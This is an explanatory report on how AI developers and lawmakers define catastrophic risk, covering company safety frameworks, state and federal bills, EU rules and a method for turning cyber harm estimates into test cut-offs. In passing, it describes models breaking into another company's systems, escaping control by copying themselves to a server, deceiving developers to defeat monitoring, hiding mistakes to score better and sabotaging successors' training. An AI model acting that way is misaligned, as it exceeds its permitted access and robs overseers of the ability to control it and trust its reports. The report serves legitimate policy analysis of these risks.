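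The legal threshold of $1 billion is lower, but for some harms it is harder to reach because the damage must come from a single incident. If criminals used AI to run millions of small frauds that cost $5 billion a month, the losses would reach $300 billion after five years, which matches the dollar figure in the Preparedness Framework. No single fraud would cost close to $1 billion, so the campaign might never meet the legal definition.

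### The first Critical model

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that none of its models had Critical abilities and that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before one did. On August 7, 2026, before it had made that update, it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

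Under the 2025 framework, if a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some of its training. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its safeguards, a term the framework doesn't define. OpenAI paused partly because of the threshold and partly to secure its research systems after the break-in at Hugging Face.

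OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating. The company said that such a model needs protection against people who use it to attack well-defended systems and against unauthorized actions by the model itself, both during development and after release in the latter case. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

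In the September 1 post, OpenAI explained its rating with evidence of Astra's abilities. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI did not estimate how many people such attacks might kill, how much they might cost, or how likely they were. Years earlier, the harm threshold had helped OpenAI decide that cybersecurity was worth testing, but it had no visible part in the decision to release Astra.

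The wording of the capability threshold mattered much more. Astra qualified because it could attack "many" hardened systems. Under OpenAI's 2023 text, it would have had to be able to find flaws of every severity in all software, and it might well not have qualified.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new definition of severe harm, so the figures from April 2025 seem to stand. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on "a framework to codify these practices". By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. It also required a review before a model moved from research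 to staff use, and another before release.

### Anthropic drops its numbers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI's first framework came out three months later with the same dollar figure. OpenAI may have borrowed the figure, since its framework acknowledged other companies' scaling policies as a contribution to the field.

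Anthropic has since dropped the numbers from its definition. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, catastrophic risk covers the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition" and leaves numerical legal thresholds to separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's threshold, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, now uses two definitions.

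An advantage of the new wording is that it can cover harms that a threshold based on deaths would miss. A permanent dictatorship could count as destabilizing global systems even if nobody died. The policy also covers an AI model that sabotages the training of its successors in a way that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely, though the sabotage might kill nobody for years.

But "catastrophic" no longer seems to have one meaning throughout the document. One capability threshold covers models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Few known chemical weapons could threaten humanity's existence or destabilize the world, so the threshold would cover hardly any of them if Anthropic applied its own footnote strictly. The company presumably has a smaller disaster in mind.

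Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for newly invented weapons, but it limits the category to those that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Countries have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths, and estimates based on excess deaths are much higher. An engineered disease that killed 100,000 people would easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but fall far short of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

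Version 3.4 of the policy is the ninth since 2023 and the fifth in 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons in May so that it would "better track the threat model of concern".

A larger change in 2026 was to what crossing a threshold triggers. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

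The industry-wide recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ most clearly for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a catastrophic weapon. The recommendation is that a developer should make a strong case that even well-funded attackers couldn't use or steal the model to cause such a catastrophe. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy proposals with governments. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself, but it promises to stay in line with them if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

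Anthropic's argument is somewhat reasonable when several companies have models of similar strength, because attackers can then use whichever is easiest to misuse. It is weaker for a company that is well ahead, since its model may be the only one that can do the damage. It is also weaker for the risk of losing control of a model inside Anthropic, which depends mostly on Anthropic. Critics may see the argument as a company excusing itself in advance.

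One of the thresholds depends more on how an AI system is used than on its abilities. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind bases its capability thresholds on severe harm but doesn't state how much harm is severe. Without a definition, outside reviewers of one of its safety cases could not judge whether the argument ruled out severe harm, so they set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. OpenAI's figures would have made the safety case much easier to prove, because it would not have had to rule out an attack that killed 500 people.

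xAI put a similar threshold in its August 2025 framework: more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Only weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure count towards it, however. If an AI system's error in air traffic control caused a collision that killed 300 people, the death toll would be three times the threshold, but the event would be of the wrong kind.

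Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, defines severe harm without a numerical threshold. Meta starts with outcomes that would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, works out what an attacker would need to cause them, and asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable the attack. If so, the model must not leave development, and Meta stops work on it if the danger can't be reduced. The word "uniquely" can matter more than any death toll because, read literally, it would exempt a model that could help kill a million people if a competitor's model could help just as much. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria.

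### A harm without a probability

Few of these companies have explained their numbers, and several give none. Justifying a death toll would not be enough, because a company also has to decide how high a probability of that harm it will accept. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies paid little attention to likelihood, and the frameworks have improved only a little since then. OpenAI says that it now estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't state a maximum acceptable probability.

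*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that without one the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two people could agree that severe harm means thousands of deaths and that a model is Critical, and still disagree about releasing it. One might accept a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster and the other only one in a million, and each could say that a risk within their own limit was "sufficiently minimized".

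In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, which states how much harm the company will accept and with what probability. The researchers considered this among the most serious gaps.

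Companies have an understandable reason not to publish a numerical risk limit, because a figure of, say, one in 10,000 a year would suggest a precision that nobody has. A rough limit would still be informative. If OpenAI announced that it would accept up to a 1% yearly chance of killing thousands of people, the public could object that this was far too high, which it can't do when the stated standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

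## How do laws define catastrophic risk, and which duties follow?

The lower harm threshold in OpenAI's legal framework comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed into law in September 2025. The law requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same threshold. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI.

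### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set no minimum number of deaths. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered "mass casualties", which it did not define, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI model committed largely on its own. It also covered other grave harms of similar severity.

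| Text | People | Damage | From a single incident? | Ban on releasing a model that poses too much risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more | Not required | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | Not required | Yes |
| SB 53 draft, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | No |
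| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Required | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Required | No |

The July draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September the threshold was 50. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list leaves out the change from 100 people to 50 because it broadened the bill. Legislators may have made that change as a concession to the bill's supporters in return for narrower wording elsewhere,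 but this is a guess.

New York took its figure of 50 from California. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she agreed with legislators to rewrite it along California's lines, and she presented the result as a common benchmark. Neither state's figure seems to rest on a calculation like the one behind Britain's limit for 50-death industrial accidents.

The legal consequences weakened as the death threshold fell. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the enacted laws have no such ban. Companies had less reason to fight over the threshold once it no longer affected whether they could release a model.

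Halving the number didn't make every part of SB 53 broader, because the wording around it also changed. Three invented cases show the effect:

| Would a risk of this event count as catastrophic? | July draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills or seriously injures 70 people | No | Yes |
| An unsupervised model steals $3 billion from a million people over a year | Yes | Probably not |
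| Hackers direct a model, step by step, in an attack on hospitals that kills 150 people | Yes | Probably not |

The year of thefts could have counted under the July draft as a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law requires a single incident. The attack on hospitals would also have counted, because that draft covered models that "assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Comparing only the two numbers would make the final law look stricter in all three cases.

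### What each clause requires

The enacted definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". Because it defines a risk, a model can meet it before anyone dies. But the law sets no probability threshold, so one developer might treat a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster as immaterial while another might worry about 1 in a million.

The risk has to come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This covers unreleased models, including those that only the developer's staff use or that thieves might steal from its servers.

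The causation clause requires that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. The model doesn't have to be the only or main cause. If a terrorist buys the chemicals, builds the device and releases the gas, a chatbot may still have contributed materially by solving the one problem he couldn't solve himself.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold. The law's list of definitions doesn't include "serious injury", and the meaning of that term could decide whether a gas leak that sends 60 people to hospital for a night meets the threshold.

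The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency or trade secrets could count. A fall in share prices doesn't count, under an exemption that the committee's September analysis describes. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $4 billion, only the $300 million would count, which is less than a third of the threshold.

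All of this harm has to arise "from a single incident". *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reads this clause as applying to deaths, injuries and property damage alike. That reading is more plausible than one that applies the clause only to property, which a lawyer could try to argue because California's text has no comma between "property" and "arising". The list of dangerous conduct is attached to the same phrase, so the property-only reading would limit the kinds of conduct that count for property damage but not for deaths.

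In that incident, the model has to do at least one of three things:

- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The law makes three exclusions. The first covers risk from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). In the earlier example of the poisoner, this excludes the thirty-nine answers that a library could have given, so the case depends on whether the fortieth was expert-level help with a listed weapon. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military strike that uses AI. The third covers harm from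 a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially, which mostly repeats the causation clause.

### Dangerous conduct is not enough

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk requires both the listed conduct and the harm, so a model's escape from its developer's control is not enough by itself. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and spends a month mining cryptocurrency. It has evaded control, but this counts as a catastrophic risk only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

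Harm above the threshold doesn't count either if it involves none of the listed conduct. Suppose a city lets a model control the chlorine in its water supply, and a mistake poisons 200 people. The model didn't help anyone make a weapon, and it stayed under its operators' control. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence, but not of murder or assault. The number of victims is four times the threshold, but the risk of such an accident would fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover it, because that bill included conduct that would be criminal through recklessness or gross negligence.

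California's law therefore mainly covers weapons, crimes and loss of control. Forecasts that include accidents, such as the expert panel's 62% for its lower threshold, cover many events that California's definition leaves out.

### What companies have to do

Most duties in SB 53 begin when a developer trains a large enough model, whether or not that model poses a catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering basic matters such as its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have further duties:

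- They must publish a framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it.
- They must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.
- They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model.
- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that they use internally, normally every three months.

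The harm threshold determines what these documents must cover. A developer must describe the capability thresholds it uses to spot models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses those thresholds itself. The committee's September analysis notes that the bill doesn't prescribe standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they handle such risks. A company could conclude that its model posed a catastrophic risk, publish that conclusion and release the model anyway. It would break the law only if it misled the public, missed a required disclosure or violated its own framework, and each violation could cost it up to $1 million.

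Whistleblower protection depends more directly on the size of the harm. The law protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who feared that a model would help someone build a weapon that could kill 30 people might not qualify on that ground. They would have to show that the company had broken the law's disclosure rules, or rely on California's general protections for employees. Under the July draft's threshold of 100, an engineer who feared 80 deaths would have had the same problem.

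New York's amended law has similar publication duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Incidents that a company must report before 50 people die

The rules for reporting incidents depend much less on mass harm. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report. Legislators have changed the list of incidents repeatedly:

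| Event | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | Federal draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights | Report | Only if it leads to death or injury | Report | Report |
| The developer loses control of the model | Only if it causes death, injury or financial loss | Only if it causes death or injury | Report | Report |
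| The model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test | Report | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not listed | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards on the model fail | Not listed | Not listed | Report | Not listed |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Report | Report | Not listed | Report |

(Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)

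The enacted California law requires a developer to report losing control of a model if this causes even one injury. Deception by a model can be reportable without any injury, but only if it materially raises the risk of a disaster above the harm threshold. For example, if a model hid its mistakes to get a better score, its developer would have to report the deception only if it materially raised that risk.

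The biggest gap in California's law is theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and hurt nobody, the law would not require a report. The July draft would have required one, but legislators limited this category to incidents that cause harm, as one of the 13 changes they made for opponents. This seems a poor place to reduce companies' paperwork, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards and the harm may come months later, when a report would be of little use as a warning.

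The final row of the table is ambiguous because California's wording requires "harm" without repeating the number. Suppose a model helps a terrorist make a weapon that could have killed thousands but kills only 12. A company might argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized because fewer than 51 people died or were seriously injured. A regulator might reply that the risk did materialize and that the death toll was low only by luck.

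### When the same definition can stop a model

The state definition reached Congress in June 2026, in a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) kept the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds but dropped the single-incident clause, so a year of small thefts by an unsupervised model could have counted. The draft also replaced "materially contribute" with a requirement that the harm come "as a result of" the model's conduct, which may be harder to prove. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office, the draft would have federalized the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

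Seven weeks later, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the frontier AI part of the plan as a separate U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It restored the single-incident clause and the phrase "materially contribute", and added cyber weapons to the list of weapons. Expert help to human hackers could therefore count, which it generally doesn't under California's law.

The more important difference is what the definition can trigger. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It could apply to the whole model or only to certain users and uses, and would cover modified versions by default. The Secretary would have to explain the finding in writing. A company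 that violated the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal liability, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, the chance must exist now, but the deaths could be years away. A court might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". If it didn't, the Secretary could halt almost any model that met the basic definition.

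A low harm threshold has different effects in a disclosure law and in an emergency law. In California's law, lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 gives a company more to disclose. In the July bill, the same change would let the government stop a product worth billions of dollars over a possible disaster half as large. Someone who distrusts the government might therefore want a low threshold for reports and a higher one for shutdowns. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, raises the opposite worry. It points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, while the government can act only on large events. Officials might learn that a model had escaped its test environment and still lack the power to stop it, because they couldn't show a risk to more than 50 people.

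The July bill would also require regular assessments by a licensed outside organization for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor would judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is closer to a probability threshold than anything in the state laws, but a model with very large benefits could pass despite a very large risk. For example, a 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, or $137 billion at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death. By that measure, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass. British inspectors' threshold for chemical sites, extended to a million deaths, would allow a chance of about 1 in 100 million a year, so the 1% chance would be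 a million times too high if it were yearly. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against benefits, so an assessor could also be far more cautious.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress as of December 4, 2026, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan, without Obernolte | By blocking dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
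| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | By refusing the approval that a developer needs before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | By blocking a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, or by issuing an emergency order |

All three would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the June draft. They also rely less on death counts. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval even before anyone had found a catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but its emergency powers would be available almost immediately.

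A law without a numeric threshold still needs a way to distinguish harms that trigger it from harms that don't. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Officials would have to decide whether a possible 20 deaths are serious enough. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the federal proposals and California's November 2026 recommendations on similar grounds, arguing that an emergency power is hard to use unless people know in advance what evidence triggers it and who may act.

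Anthropic's proposed federal law would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The outlet also reported that the proposal would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

### Europe counts a single death

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no numerical threshold for harm, such as 50 people or $1 billion.

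The EU's definition can include harms that the American ones miss. A surveillance state in which nobody died could count because of the damage to fundamental rights, but it probably wouldn't count in California. However, a company and a regulator can read "significant impact" very differently. Under the EU's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply with the law, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies therefore have much the same freedom as they do in California.

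The EU sets a specific and very low threshold for serious incidents. An incident qualifies if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death.

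If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user who then dies, the death could count as a serious incident in Europe. In California it would count only if it fell into one of four listed categories. One of these is loss of control, but a chatbot can behave badly without escaping anyone's control. Europe's rule will catch more problems early, but a model with hundreds of millions of users will be loosely connected to many deaths, and regulators may struggle to tell which reports matter.

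The penalties also differ in size. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The limits on which models and companies count

These harm thresholds matter only if the law covers the model. American laws and bills base coverage on the amount of computation used in training, and they place heavier duties on larger companies.

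| Law or bill | Training computation | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties |
| June 2026 federal draft | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million for any duty, over $500 million for the heavier ones |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years for the heavier duties |
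| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk | No revenue minimum |

A developer's revenue is a weak indicator of the danger it poses. A startup could raise $3 billion, sell nothing and train one of the world's most capable models. California would require it to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but not to write a safety framework. The June federal draft would have exempted it from the frontier developer rules altogether. A revenue limit spares small companies the cost of compliance, and most of them pose little risk, but a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to write a safety framework.

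The limit on computation could exempt far more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he counted computation as California's statute does, those models are not frontier models under it, however capable they are.

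SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so a risk that one of these Claude models would help kill 1,000 people would not legally count. Anthropic's published framework would not have to cover the model, and if the disaster happened, SB 53 would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it to. Anthropic may well apply its safety rules to these models anyway, since its own policy doesn't depend on California's limit, but a law is partly meant to cover companies that wouldn't do so voluntarily.

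It is not entirely clear which computation counts toward California's limit. The state adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, so a model could cross the limit after its initial training. The statute doesn't mention computation that a company uses on a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, whereas the EU counts the generation of synthetic data. A developer could train a small model on the output of a very large one, and the small model might stay below California's limit even though much of its ability came from the larger model's training.

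SB 53's July draft would have handled this better, because it used the 10^26 limit to identify developers and then applied its duties to all their foundation models. Once Anthropic had trained one model above the limit, the duties would have covered its smaller models too, unless the company explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped the coverage of smaller models as another of their 13 concessions. This may have looked like a minor simplification at the time, because people expected the most capable models to use the most computation.

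Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. He later signed SB 53, which has the same limit of 10^26 operations. A limit on computation is still useful because developers can usually tell before training whether a model will cross it, whereas nobody can predict exactly what the model will be able to do. But a fixed limit covers less as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, just above the EU's presumption threshold but far below California's limit.

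The EU can also designate a model below its limit as a systemic risk, a power California lacks. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

The July FRONTIER Act would have required federal officials to set the limit at a level that covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If more efficient training lets smaller models do more damage, officials would need to lower the limit to meet that requirement. But the bill would have allowed them only to raise it.

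## How is a harm threshold turned into a test that a model can pass or fail?

Testers can observe only what a model does under controlled conditions, such as how far it gets in a simulated cyberattack. To apply a harm threshold such as 50 deaths, someone has to estimate how much harm that ability would cause in the world. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied Koessler and colleagues' proposed risk modeling to the thresholds published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They wanted minimum thresholds that all three companies could share and outsiders could check. They arrived at one for cyberattacks and, by a different method, one for automated AI research, but none for biological weapons.

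### From a cyberattack to a test score

The conversion for cyberattacks has five steps:

1. Describe the scenarios. The paper has ten, from phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks on a whole country.
2. Estimate the baseline harm, which is the yearly damage without AI. For each scenario, this is attempts × chance of success × average damage.
3. Estimate the added harm by repeating the calculation for the extra attacks that AI makes possible.
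4. Choose an indicator, which is a test whose score reflects an attacker's chance of success.
5. Choose a cut-off, which is the score at which extra safeguards begin.

Here are three of the ten scenarios, for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The figures assume that anyone could sign up to use the model.

| Scenario | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI per year |
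|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 80 million × 10% × $10,000 = $80 billion | 16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 × 50% × $4 million = $100 billion | 5,000 × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 × 10% × $3 billion = $18 billion | 1.2 × 0.2% × $3 billion = $7 million |
| All ten scenarios | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

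Only the $500 billion total comes from outside research. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers in each row so that the baseline would add up to it, and they describe those numbers as illustrations.

They wanted the indicator to be a test that the best models hadn't mastered, that other researchers had validated, and that measured something close to a real attack. They rejected a popular set of hacking puzzles because models already solved about 93% of them, and chose a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed this test in 6 of 10 runs, which is where the 60% in the ransomware row comes from. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, and no model released before 2026 had completed it.

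The proposed cut-off is any full completion within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The rule has to specify a budget because models get further when they can use more tokens. It also requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't, because the lower end of the chosen interval (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever there is at least one success. The rule is also likely to miss a model that succeeds only occasionally. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), which would leave it below the cut-off.

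The bigger problem is that the cut-off doesn't follow from the harm calculation. If the model never completed the test, the estimate of added harm would fall only from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion, still about 50 times the $1 billion in California's law. Most of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes that the test doesn't measure. The $49.9 billion is probably too high for a weaker model, since it assumes the model would help phishers as much as Mythos Preview does. Anyone who treated $1 billion a year as the limit would have to set the capability threshold much lower, perhaps at the ability to write convincing scam emails in bulk.

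Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They justify it as the point where a model goes from no completions to some, which they think is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%. This seems a reasonable way to choose a test, but it means the cut-off is an ordinary capability threshold presented alongside a harm estimate.

The harm estimate is more useful for deciding who should have access to a model:

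| Who can use a model like Mythos Preview | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone who signs up | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone who signs up, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open service gives them. The multipliers behind this table are guesses, and nobody has shown that vetting customers works that well. The finding that an open service exceeds $1 billion is more robust. It holds even if the baseline is only $100 billion, or if defenders' use of AI cancels out all the added phishing and other common crime, which would leave about $18 billion.

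A shared cut-off would also have made a practical difference in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

### Two models with the same expected deaths

Anterola and colleagues chose expected harm as their measure for misuse because it puts different companies' thresholds on one scale. It also counts every harm, however small, whereas a fixed harm threshold ignores everything below it.

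Model A causes an average of two accidents a year, each killing 60 people. Model B never causes small accidents, but each year it has a 1 in 25,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 3 million. Each model causes an expected 120 deaths a year.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an event that kills at least 50 | 86% | 0.004% | Model A |
| Yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1 million | 0% | 0.004% | Model B |
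| Expected deaths per year | 120 | 120 | Neither |

The ranking at a threshold of 50 deaths can easily reverse. If Model A caused three accidents a year that killed 40 people each, its expected deaths would still be 120, but none of its accidents would count and Model B would look worse. With a threshold of a million deaths, Model A would get a perfect score even if it had an accident every day and killed 21,900 people a year.

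Expected harm avoids both problems, but it depends on numbers that may be impossible to check. A few years of records would show whether Model A causes two accidents a year, but Model B could run for decades without anyone learning whether its risk was 1 in 25,000 or 1 in 2,500. The higher risk would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year instead of 120.

Many people would also consider Model B worse even if both estimates were exact. Model A's developer could fix it or switch it off after the first few accidents, whereas Model B's developer might have no warning before the pandemic.

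### How other industries treat large accidents

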